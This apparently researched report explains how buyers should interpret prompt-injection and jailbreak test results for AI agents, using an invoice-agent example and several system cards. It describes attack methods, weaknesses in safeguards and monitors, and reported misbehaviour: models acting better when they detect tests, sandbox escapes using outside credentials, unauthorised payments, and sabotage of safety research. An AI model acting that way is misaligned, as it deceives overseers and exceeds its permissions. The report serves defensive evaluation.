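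Opus 5 looked like the second-safest of the four models against the earlier attacker but had the highest ASR against the stronger one. A weak test can therefore rank models in the wrong order as well as understate their risk. Sonnet 5 did best against both attackers, but its ASR rose about 65-fold with the stronger one.

The filter reduced the stronger attacker's success against Opus 5 to 18.21% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

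The figures describe Anthropic's whole system, not each model alone, because the classifiers passed many requests to the older Opus 4.8. In the stronger test of Fable 5.1, every successful attack was on a reply from Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. That's encouraging, but the classifiers had already removed the most suspicious-looking requests, so those 2,826 weren't a random sample. Opus 5 and Fable 5 were vulnerable themselves, not just through the older model.

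Anthropic considers these conditions much more favourable to the attacker than real ones. Gray Swan trained both versions of Shade on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and anyone who makes 200 attempts risks being noticed.

This is a fair objection to treating the invoice agent's 90.93% pass rate as a forecast. A company that receives 200 strange invoices from one supplier will probably call the supplier about them. But if the vendor sells the same agent to anyone, a criminal can buy a copy, practise on it privately and send the target only the one invoice that works.

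Gray Swan also trained the earlier version of Shade on older Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones, a limitation that a determined attacker wouldn't have. An attacker described as "adaptive" may therefore never have trained against the model whose results are reported, so a buyer should ask which system it was trained on.

The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection, based on its result in a browser test that Anthropic called adaptive in July. In September, Anthropic explained that the attacks in the test, which by then had 110 environments, came from work against Opus 4.7 and that it had then applied them to newer models. None succeeded against Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. This is good evidence of resistance to attacks made for an older model, but weaker evidence of resistance to attackers who practise on the current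 product. The Decoder's article also mentions OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

A 0% attack success rate in one test does not show that a model will resist attacks in other settings or stronger attacks in the same kind of setting. In February 2026, as VentureBeat reported, attacks on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed every time, even with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Seven months later, the stronger version of Shade broke newer Claude models in nearly every coding scenario it tried, though those scenarios may have been harder to defend than February's.

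### What a seller can claim after each kind of test

A good result supports a stronger claim when the attacker had more knowledge, skill and time. None of the five kinds of test supports the claim that an agent is "secure against prompt injection".

| Test | What a low ASR supports |
|---|---|
| Static templates | The agent resists these particular published attacks. |
| Replayed human attacks | The agent resists most attacks that worked on certain other models, and can be compared with models that faced the same attacks. |
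| Automated adaptive attacker | This program rarely succeeded, given this many attempts and this much practice on this system. |
| Live human red team | These people rarely succeeded, given this much time, access and reward. |
| Informed testers with a large budget | Experts who knew the safeguards and tried hard to break them mostly failed. |

A bad result is easier to interpret. If static attack templates succeed against the invoice agent, a buyer knows it is vulnerable without a red team. A vendor can therefore start with cheap tests and leave stronger ones until the agent passes, but it does need to run them then.

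Even the strongest test gives only a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve. Suppose an attacker breaks the invoice agent in 12 of 40 scenarios. A more skilled attacker with the same access could reuse those attacks and look for ways to break the other 28. Apart from chance and mistakes by the judge, the number of scenarios that someone can break is therefore at least 12, and it could be higher. Nasr and colleagues similarly say that failing to break a defence in a test doesn't prove that the defence is sound.

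An adaptive ASR depends on the access the tester had. An outsider who can't see the agent's prompt, practise on a copy or try more than twice may do much worse than the tester. An adaptive ASR of 30% can therefore understate the success rate of a criminal with a copy of the product and overstate that of an opportunist who sends a single email. The vendor should report what the attacker in the test knew and could do, and the buyer should compare that with the attackers it expects.

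A company that needs an upper limit on its losses can't get one from an ASR. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* recommends designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep outside text away from the decisions that control the agent. If the bank's system refuses payments to accounts the finance team hasn't registered, a doctored invoice can't make the agent pay a stranger, however it is worded. It could still make the agent overpay a registered supplier, unless the bank also limits the amount.

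## Does the result apply to the product bought, and for how long?

A buyer rarely gets exactly the system that was tested. Suppose the invoice vendor ran its 500 tests on an agent that could only propose payments, with a filter screening every email. The finance director then switches on automatic payment, connects the agent to the company's shared drive and turns off the filter. The 98% pass rate applies only to the vendor's configuration, and no calculation can convert it into a rate for the finance director's.

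The product's system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) may differ from the one in the test. Its tools and permissions may differ too, and these determine how much harm a successful attack can do. Many models have a setting for how much they reason before acting, which Anthropic calls "thinking", and the product may use a different setting from the test. Safeguards may be on in one product and off in another. Some products also pass certain requests to a different model, called a fallback, so the model named in the contract may not handle every request.

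### Opus 4.8 in a browser: 31.5% or 0.5%?

Safeguards alone can greatly change a result. For its May 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic had professional red-teamers develop prompt injections for 129 web environments, with ten attempts in each. A program checked whether each injection had worked.

| Thinking | Safeguards | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
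| On | Off | 31.5% | 62.8% (81 of 129) |
| On | On | 0.5% | 3.9% (5 of 129) |
| Off | Off | 17.8% | 46.5% (60 of 129) |
| Off | On | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With thinking on, the safeguards cut successful attempts from about 406 to six or seven, if all 1,290 attempts count. The true total may be smaller, because Anthropic counts only the injections that the model viewed.

The red-teamers had made the attacks in this test for Opus 4.7, although VentureBeat describes the attacker as adapting in real time. An attacker who practised on Opus 4.8 itself might achieve a higher success rate than either 31.5% or 0.5%.

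Which figure applies depends on how the buyer gets the model. Anthropic designed the test for its browser products, such as Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork. Other companies use the model through an API, which lets their software send it requests. VentureBeat reports that API access doesn't include the safeguards. Anthropic is less definite. It says it adds probes, small detectors trained on the model's internal activity, by default to "most of our agentic products". VentureBeat's advice to get written confirmation of which figure applies is therefore sensible.

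| How the buyer uses Opus 4.8 | Closest published rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| Staff use Claude in Chrome or Cowork, with thinking on | 0.5% |
| The company builds a browser agent on the API, with thinking on and no safeguards | 31.5% |
| The same, with thinking off | 17.8% |
| A vendor sells a browser agent built on the API | 31.5% or 17.8%, until the vendor shows results with its own safeguards |
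| A vendor sells an invoice agent that reads email and never opens a browser | None of these |

A vendor that quotes 0.5% for a browser agent on the bare API is understating the measured rate of 31.5% about 60-fold. The vendor probably can't copy the missing safeguard, since API customers don't normally see the internal activity that the probes read. Its actual rate could also be higher than 31.5%, because its own prompt and tools could make the agent easier to attack than the one Anthropic tested.

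Nor can a vendor assume that safeguards will help as much elsewhere as they did in the browser. These are Anthropic's single-attempt rates for Opus 4.8 in three settings, all with thinking on:

| Setting | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 31.5% | 0.5% | 98% |
| Coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 70% |
| Operating a computer | 7.14% | 5.11% | 28% |

The attackers differed between settings, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the setting. But when the attacker had 200 attempts at each computer task, the safeguards made no measurable difference. Attacks succeeded at least once in seven of 14 scenarios without the safeguards and in eight with them.

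The effect of thinking is just as hard to predict. Turning thinking off lowered the attack success rate from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser but raised it from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding. A vendor that turns thinking off to save money needs to test the agent again.

Even "with safeguards" is too vague if the report doesn't say which version of the safeguards was tested. In earlier browser tests of Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured a rate of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

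### One model, two sets of results

In September 2026, Anthropic published one system card for two configurations of the same model. Claude Fable 5.1 is on general sale with extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is available to vetted customers with looser ones. For ordinary chat, the card gives results both for the API without a system prompt and for claude.ai, the consumer product, with a nearly final version of its system prompt.

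| Test | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful single requests answered harmlessly | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Appropriate behaviour in long conversations about suicide and self-harm | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Appropriate behaviour in long conversations about child safety | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Appropriate behaviour in long conversations about elections | 90% (± 5) | 88% (± 6) |
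| Harmless single requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |

The underlying model is the same in both columns, but its failure rate on single harmful requests is about 11 times higher on the API (5.33%) than on claude.ai (0.47%). Anthropic attributes the lower rate on claude.ai to the safety instructions in its system prompt, and encourages developers who build on the API to add similar ones. The prompt slightly increases unwanted refusals, and it made no clear difference in conversations about elections.

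The choice of column can also change which model looks safer. On single harmful requests, Opus 5 scored higher than Fable 5.1 on the API (96.34% to 94.67%) but lower on claude.ai (98.54% to 99.53%). A buyer who used the claude.ai column to choose a model for an API product would pick the one that scored lower on the API.

In one table on elections, the claude.ai score in the row labelled Mythos 5.1 is for Fable 5.1, as a note explains. Both columns also leave out other protections that Anthropic uses in production, such as real-time probes, so even the claude.ai figures don't describe the complete product.

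Some published results are for configurations that customers can't buy. Anthropic tested browser attacks on Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork. With no safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded, and none did in "auto mode", which combines probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Cowork always runs the probes, so no customer gets the version without safeguards. A customer who turns auto mode off gets the probes without the classifier, and the results include no rate for that combination.

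Results can also be labeled with the wrong configuration. Gray Swan found that its earlier runs of Claude 5 models "without thinking" had used thinking. Anthropic had changed the API's default, so thinking stayed on unless the tester turned it off. In the corrected computer-use tests, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.18% of the time with thinking and 3.57% without. A vendor that relies on a default could switch configurations without noticing if the default changes.

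An outside test may cover a version of a model that never went on sale. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, received an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. METR was testing capability, but a safety result for an early version may also not apply to the product sold.

### When a different model answers

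In Anthropic's products, Fable 5.1's classifiers send requests that look risky, such as those about hacking, to an older model. In the coding tests with Gray Swan's earlier automated attacker, that older model, Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the requests to Fable 5.1 that received a valid response. The published 9.26% attack success rate for Fable 5.1 is therefore almost entirely a result for Opus 4.8.

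If the fallback answers a share f of the requests, the rate for the whole system is:

ASR = f × ASR of the fallback + (1 − f) × ASR of the main model

Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that the fallback answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The formula gives 0.95 × 9.77% + 0.05 × 0% = 9.28%, which matches the published rate apart from rounding. As in the test with the stronger attacker, the requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself weren't a random sample.

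The browser tests without safeguards show a similar pattern. An older model took over in about 16% of the attempts against Fable 5.1, but those attempts account for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. So attacks succeeded roughly 12% of the time when an older model took over and 0.9% of the time when it didn't.

Not every customer gets this fallback. When Anthropic released the earlier Fable 5 in June, it said that its apps switched models automatically and notified the user, but that the API didn't switch by default. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that flagged requests through the API returned only a refusal. Independent testers had to choose between a "pure" score for Fable 5 alone and a "practical" one that included refusals and fallbacks. In the coding tool Claude Code, they also had to search a separate log to see which model had answered.

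When an invoice looks suspicious, an invoice agent can either pass it to a fallback model, which may be easier to fool, or refuse to process it, which is safe but leaves a supplier unpaid. The vendor should report which arrangement it tested, what share of requests the fallback model answered, and how each model performed.

The share of requests that go to the fallback can also change with a new release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Since Fable 5.2 answers more requests itself, the system's overall rate may be quite different even if neither model has become easier to attack.

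### What makes a result expire

A benchmark score can become outdated without a new model version, because the configuration can change while the name stays the same. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard that secretly lowered the quality of answers to people who seemed to be developing rival models. By 11 June, after protests, it had switched to a visible fallback. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to an older model, but the same question got a normal answer shortly afterwards. A contract that specifies only the model's name would not have covered either change.

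Buyers also change the product. If the finance director lets the invoice agent edit suppliers' bank details, a doctored invoice can be used to trick the agent into changing them, which was impossible during the vendor's tests. The agent may resist attacks as well as before, but those tests included no attacks that use the new tool.

New attacks can make a result obsolete even if the agent doesn't change. Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate near zero on Anthropic's previous browser test. Anthropic then commissioned new attacks in more complex environments, and the rate without safeguards was 31.5%. In coding tests, Gray Swan's standard attack program found no successful attacks against Anthropic's latest models, so the two companies trained a stronger one. It succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 57.5% of scenarios within 200 attempts, with thinking on and safeguards off. Anthropic warns readers not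 to compare these coding results with those in earlier system cards.

Published test items create a different problem, contamination. If the scenarios and correct outcomes appear in a model's training data, the model may learn to pass those particular tests without becoming safer in general. AgentDojo, InjecAgent and AgentHarm have been public since 2024. Fable 5.1's training data includes public websites, and its knowledge extends to June 2026, so the data could include material from all three. This doesn't prove that contamination raised any of Fable 5.1's scores.

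Anthropic tries to avoid contamination by keeping its browser environments out of training. This is good practice, but outsiders can't easily check that the environments were excluded because the training data is proprietary. A vendor can look for contamination by writing new scenarios of the same kind and difficulty. If its agent passes 98% of the published scenarios and 85% of the new ones, the published score is probably inflated.

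### When to test again

These cases suggest several events that should trigger a retest:

| Trigger | What to test |
|---|---|
| The buyer is about to put the agent into service | The buyer's own configuration, including attacks |
| The model or its fallback changes | The full set of scenarios |
| The system prompt, thinking setting or safeguards change | Attacks, and ordinary work in case refusals have increased |
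| The agent gets a new tool or permission | New scenarios that use it |
| A stronger attack or a refreshed benchmark appears | The new attacks on the unchanged agent |
| The test scenarios become public | Unpublished scenarios, from the next model version onwards |
| The agent causes a serious incident | Variations on what went wrong |

VentureBeat recommends the first of these, advising buyers to run their own injection test before any agent ships and to set the passing threshold in advance. CAISI's view that security evaluations must keep up with attackers supports retesting after new attacks. The other triggers are inferences from the cases above, and a buyer who wants them would need to put them in the contract.

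A small retest can miss a serious decline. Suppose an update raises the invoice agent's true failure rate from 2% to 6%. A rerun of 50 independent scenarios would find at least one failure about 95% of the time. But it would also do so about 64% of the time if the rate were still 2%, so the vendor could learn very little from a single failure. Fifty scenarios are enough to detect a drastic increase in the failure rate, but detecting a more modest one requires a test closer in size to the original.

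### Models that recognise tests

A result may also fail to apply in real use because the model detected the test and behaved more carefully than it otherwise would. Test environments often contain clues, such as invented company names or a temptation that seems too convenient.

In September 2025, Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported that Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time in one set of automated tests. It generally behaved unusually well after recognising a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more in some cases. Even then, it behaved at least as well as its predecessors, so recognition explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspected that noticing a test reminded the model of its ethical principles, and that it wasn't trying to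 fool anyone.

Later models show the same tendency to varying degrees. Opus 4.8 mentioned that it might be in a test less often than some earlier models but more often than others. It could very consistently tell real transcripts from most of Anthropic's test transcripts. Making it less aware of tests changed its behaviour only moderately. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than prior models did. In November, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 mentioned suspecting a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic considers their behaviour in real settings harder to predict as a result.

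Most of this evidence comes from tests of how models behave on their own initiative, so it may not apply equally to prompt injection. If it does apply, the test result could understate the failure rate in real use. Suppose the invoice agent recognises a share r of its test runs as tests and never fails in those. If it fails 2% of all runs, its failure rate in the runs it takes to be real is 2% / (1 − r). That is 4% if it recognises half of the runs, and 20% if it recognises nine in ten. Nobody can measure r from the transcripts, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Using real past invoices with small alterations would remove some of the signs that a run is a test.

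### Monitoring after certification

In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) proved that testing before certification can't by itself limit how often an agent does harm afterwards if an attacker stays inactive until the certificate is final. Singh's remedy is to keep monitoring the agent and permanently withdraw its certificate if failures become too frequent.

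A monitor of this kind needs a reference failure rate, p₀, and a higher rate, r, that would be unacceptable. After t tasks with K failures, it calculates how much better r explains the results than p₀ does:

M = (r/p₀)ᴷ × ((1 − r)/(1 − p₀))ᵗ⁻ᴷ

The agent stops for good when M reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. With α at 5%, the limit is 20. If p₀ is 2% and r is 10% for the invoice agent, each failure multiplies M by 5 and each safe task multiplies it by about 0.92. Two failures at the start would bring M to 25 and stop the agent. After 20 safe tasks, it would take three failures in a row to stop it.

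An attacker can exploit a monitor that tests for only one bad rate. With these settings, a steady failure rate just under 5% would on average lower M, so the agent could fail more than twice as often as the reference rate and might never trigger an alarm. Singh therefore averages M over many values of r. This limits how far the failure rate can exceed the reference rate, even if the attacker knows the rule and can see M's current value.

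Singh tested the method against such an attacker in 48 sets of 24 tasks. Violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per set, and the monitor withdrew the certificate in 45 of the 48 sets. It raised no false alarms in 48 comparison sets without attacks. But the agent performed an average of only 12.21 of the 24 tasks per set, so much of the improvement came from doing less work. Violations per task performed fell from 0.50 to about 0.31.

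Singh notes that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework already calls for monitoring after release, and that Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set it up. But the method works only if somebody finds out reliably and quickly whether each task went wrong. A company may learn that its invoice agent paid the wrong account only when the real supplier complains a month later, and by then the agent may have made many more payments. Even a quick alarm can't recover the first €200,000, so large payments still need a limit or a human check before the money leaves.

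## What do developers and independent testers publish today?

Most companies that sell AI agents publish little or nothing about how safely those agents behave. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025, from ChatGPT Agent to business products such as Microsoft Copilot Studio. Only four had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 25 of the 30, the developer disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 the researchers found no information about third-party testing.

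The researchers read public documents and tried demonstrations but ran no safety tests, so a blank entry means only that they found nothing public. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% replied, and four of the 30 made substantive comments. The researchers' method cannot establish that developers are withholding evidence of their safety practices, as the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* says they are. Some companies may show their results to customers who ask, and others may never have run the tests.

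The index has eight safety fields for each agent. More than half of the 240 fields are blank, and business products have the most gaps:

| Type of agent | Blank safety fields |
|---|---|
| Business workflow agents (13) | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents (5) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat assistants with tools (12) | 42 of 96 (44%) |

An invoice agent has most in common with the first group, where companies tend to publish security certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. These cover how a company protects its data and systems, so a finance director can't learn from them how often the agent obeys a doctored invoice. HubSpot, for example, lists certificates for its Breeze agents and names the firm that tried to break into the system, but Staufer and colleagues found no account of the firm's methods or results.

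Nearly all 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, but the index counts only documents about the agent, so a vendor gets no credit for the underlying model's system card. This rule is strict but reasonable, because prompts, tools and safeguards can change a result considerably. For example, the buyer of an invoice agent built on Claude can read hundreds of pages about Claude without finding anything about the agent.

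News reports sometimes reveal more about an agent's safety than its developer does. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, but security researchers publicly reported several prompt injection weaknesses in it during 2025. Eight of the 30 agents in the study had known incidents or reported security concerns.

The index leaves out specialised products, so it wouldn't include an invoice agent, and its entries are almost a year old. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information about what agents can do and little about their safety. The two editions use different criteria for choosing agents, so comparing them can't show whether disclosure has improved.

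### What the model developers disclose

Model developers publish much more, though until recently a buyer could hardly compare their results. In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared what four developers had published about prompt injection, and no two had provided the same kind of information. Anthropic gave attack success rates for four settings. OpenAI gave a single robustness score for connectors, Google claimed that Gemini 3 had become more resistant but gave no number, and Meta described the safeguards it offers for its Llama models.

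OpenAI reported a score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking, which means the failure rate rose about 18-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI didn't describe this as a regression. By September it had stopped using the test because, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), recent models had saturated it. Retiring an easy test makes sense, but buyers can no longer use it to check whether later models recovered.

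The table shows what the four developers have disclosed more recently. Its Meta entry repeats VentureBeat's spring entry, and its Google entry relies on press coverage and commentary.

| | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google, Gemini 4 | Meta, Llama safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | Tool use, coding, computer use, browser | Tool use, coding, computer use | Those in Gray Swan's benchmark | Simulated tasks in AgentDojo |
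| Attacks | Replayed human attacks, automated attackers | Replayed human attacks, automated attacker | Replayed human attacks | AgentDojo's public attacks |
| Unit | ASR | ASR, and share of attacks resisted | ASR | ASR |
| Attempts | Up to 200 | 1, 10 and 15 | Not given in press coverage | Single score |
| Safeguards | On and off | On in Gray Swan's test | Not given in press coverage | On and off |
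| Outside involvement | Gray Swan | Gray Swan | Gray Swan's benchmark | None found |
| Weakness admitted | More bad answers to single harmful requests | Reasoning harder to monitor | More aware of being tested | Not applicable |

Meta reports that the attack success rate (ASR) on AgentDojo fell from 17.6% without safeguards to 1.75% with two combined. The results measure the safeguards on a public benchmark and give a buyer little idea of how a product built on a newer Meta model would perform. Anthropic, a competitor, reported an ASR of 16.5% within 15 attempts for one of those newer models, Muse Spark.

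Chinese developers appear to publish the least. Of the five agents in the index from companies incorporated in China, only Z.ai's came with a published safety framework. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, had public information for one of the eight safety fields, tied with Manus for the fewest. Two native Chinese speakers checked the index's coverage of safety frameworks, including those published only in Mandarin. Staufer and colleagues caution, however, that the companies may comply with standards without saying so publicly. For these models, outsiders' tests are often better evidence, such as the public attack competition that measured a 4.8% ASR against Kimi K2.

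### Three developers on one benchmark

The main improvement since spring is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report results on Gray Swan's benchmark of replayed attacks. These are the rates within 15 attempts that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September:

| Model | ASR within 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
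| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Anthropic used 1,804 attacks and OpenAI 1,810, so the two versions are probably close to identical. Each company tested its newest model with safeguards on, although the safeguards differ. The comparison is imperfect but far better than comparing OpenAI's 0.963 with Anthropic's 31.5% for Opus 4.8 in a browser.

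Google's results are harder to compare with the others. *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports an ASR on this benchmark of 0.7% for Gemini 4 Argon and zero for Gemini 4 Carbon, but doesn't give the number of attempts. If 0.7% is the rate for one attempt, Argon did worse than Fable 5.1, which had 0.1%, but if it is the rate within 15 attempts, Argon did better. The benchmark has only a few dozen scenarios, so a gap that small could be chance. Carbon's perfect result is of limited use to most buyers for now, because Google is offering the model first to selected cyber defenders.

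A shared benchmark is also a useful check on a developer's own tests. In OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in outside content), Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red both in this test and in training the model, so the score may partly reflect training against the same attacker. OpenAI generated half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks with an attacker it had kept out of training, but it describes no such precaution for prompt injection.

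If each attack had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time. This kind of calculation usually overstates the measured rate, but Gray Swan measured a higher rate, 8.5%. Gray Swan's attacks were probably harder for Astra to resist than OpenAI's own, though the settings differ, so this isn't proof.

### Tests without an attacker

Some of the results most relevant to an invoice agent appear far from the prompt injection pages. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted harmful outcomes such as unauthorised payments. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when the model must ask the user before acting.

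| Unauthorised transactions | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult, so the rates aren't forecasts for ordinary work. They do give a buyer reason to ask whether the vendor's agent uses the policy. OpenAI describes it as the default for users, but a vendor that writes its own instructions may have left it out. The policy doesn't help with everything. Astra's rate of leaking data was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.

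Anthropic tests for a different kind of overstepping, which is escaping from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. It gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox and made most of the tasks impossible to solve without escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Some of this large improvement could come from Mythos 5.2's greater tendency to suspect that it is being tested.

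### Reading a system card

Long system cards can still leave out what a reader needs to interpret a score. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator thezvi praises the length of Google's 14-page model card and 217-page safety report, but complains that many scores come without enough explanation to show what they mean. Google also compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash in some places and Gemini 3.1 Pro in others, and thezvi argues that it chose whichever made Argon look better. A reader can check for this by seeing whether the same earlier model appears in every comparison.

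A card can also change after publication. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September and revised it on the 9th, 22nd and 29th. Among other changes, it corrected health results obtained with a wrong setting and added results for new versions of some alignment tests. OpenAI also warns that the card's scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the scores at launch. OpenAI lists these changes, but a buyer who cites the card in a contract should keep a dated copy.

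### Regressions beneath reassuring headlines

A developer can disclose a bad result and still leave most readers with a good impression. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, accuse Anthropic of this in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. They assessed the reporting rather than the models, comparing the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

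The researchers point to three regressions in Mythos 5. The UK's AI Security Institute found it about seven times as likely as older models to undermine safety research tasks. Mythos 5 and its safeguards were also worse at blocking prompt injections, and the model handled conversations about self-harm less well. Anthropic reported all three, but the researchers think it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline.

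The criticism is only partly fair to Anthropic's summary, where the company acknowledges "some regressions" on suicide and self-harm. The summary is at the front of the card, so the admission is easy to find. Anthropic also says there that changes to the claude.ai system prompt largely fixed the regressions, but companies that use the model through the API don't get that prompt.

The criticism is stronger on prompt injection. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on attacks against agents, but its coding and computer-use scores fall between theirs, so it did worse than one of the earlier models on each. The summary then highlights Mythos 5's result on Gray Swan's benchmark, which was the best at the time, and a hurried buyer would probably remember that result.

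A buyer cannot judge the sevenfold increase without knowing the underlying rates. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and one from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold, but the second would matter far more.

Simula found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and treats the problem as common to the leading developers. It also found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because those results depend on internal test software, large computing budgets or configurations that the public API doesn't offer. Anthropic had stopped giving some details about contaminated training data, but it still disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about contamination and about how its models compare with competitors'.

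Later cards state some bad news more prominently. In its summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls the results on harmful requests mixed and says the model gave undesirable responses to single requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. OpenAI includes Astra's reduced monitorability in its opening list of the most important things to know. For Mythos 5.2, thezvi noticed that some safeguard scores had fallen again but considered most still very high.

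### Who are the independent testers?

Outside testers have less reason to report favourable results, but many depend on developers in some way. The UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives them access, and buyers may read the findings in the developer's own card, as with the institute's result for Mythos 5.

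Gray Swan is the most important outside source on prompt injection, and it has the closest ties to developers. Besides running its competitions and benchmark, it trained the stronger version of Shade with Anthropic and worked with OpenAI on the Astra evaluation. These ties give it a commercial reason to stay on good terms with companies it ranks. But its work has produced embarrassing results for both Anthropic and OpenAI, including the 90.93% ASR against Opus 5 in coding.

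Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, from December 2026, brings together 17 benchmarks. Its success rates for prompt injection within 15 attacks range from 2.3% to 94.3%. The lowest is above the 1.0% Anthropic published for Fable 5.1 in September, so a buyer would need to check that the models, attacks and safeguards match before using the tracker's figures alongside those from system cards.

Some independent tests cover what a developer left out. VentureBeat describes a Promptfoo test in which the success rate of jailbreaks against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue the conversation. OpenAI's card for that model has no equivalent figure. The Astra card does include attackers that adapt over several turns and shows how the model's success rate falls as they make more attempts.

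### The price of a jailbreak

The research group FAR.AI publishes a leaderboard that ranks models by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak with its software. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as cyberattacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the group broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, wrote the software to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models under the same conditions.

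| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all domains, $24 for cyberattacks |

Unlike an attack success rate, a price lets a reader compare the attacker's effort with what the attacker stands to gain. The $14,000 figure is a lower limit, because testers who find no working attack can estimate only how much spending would probably not be enough.

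The prices depend on the attacker's skill. FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker and says expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. It also held back some attacks, and it doesn't treat a good result as a certificate of security.

FAR.AI is a non-profit organisation, so it has less to gain from a developer's goodwill than a commercial tester does. But it also promotes its own Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which it published alongside the leaderboard and suggests governments could require when they buy AI systems. Alarming results make that suggestion more persuasive. This is a reason to read the technical report as well as the announcement, though not to reject the measurements.

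The leaderboard tests whether a user can get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. None of its results involve instructions hidden in a document, which is the relevant danger for an invoice agent. GPT-5.6 Sol shares first place on the leaderboard, but attackers succeeded against it 27.0% of the time within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark.

### Ratings from security vendors

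Security companies also publish ratings of agents. Adversa AI's *Gemini Agent Security Risks*, part of a rating called AIRQ, scores Google's agent out of four in categories such as memory, planning and tool use. A higher score seems to mean more risk. Gemini gets 2 for planning and 3 for memory, with a note that an attacker could plant lasting instructions in its memory. The explanations cite documentation and known kinds of attack, so the scores are expert judgements and can't be converted into attack success rates.

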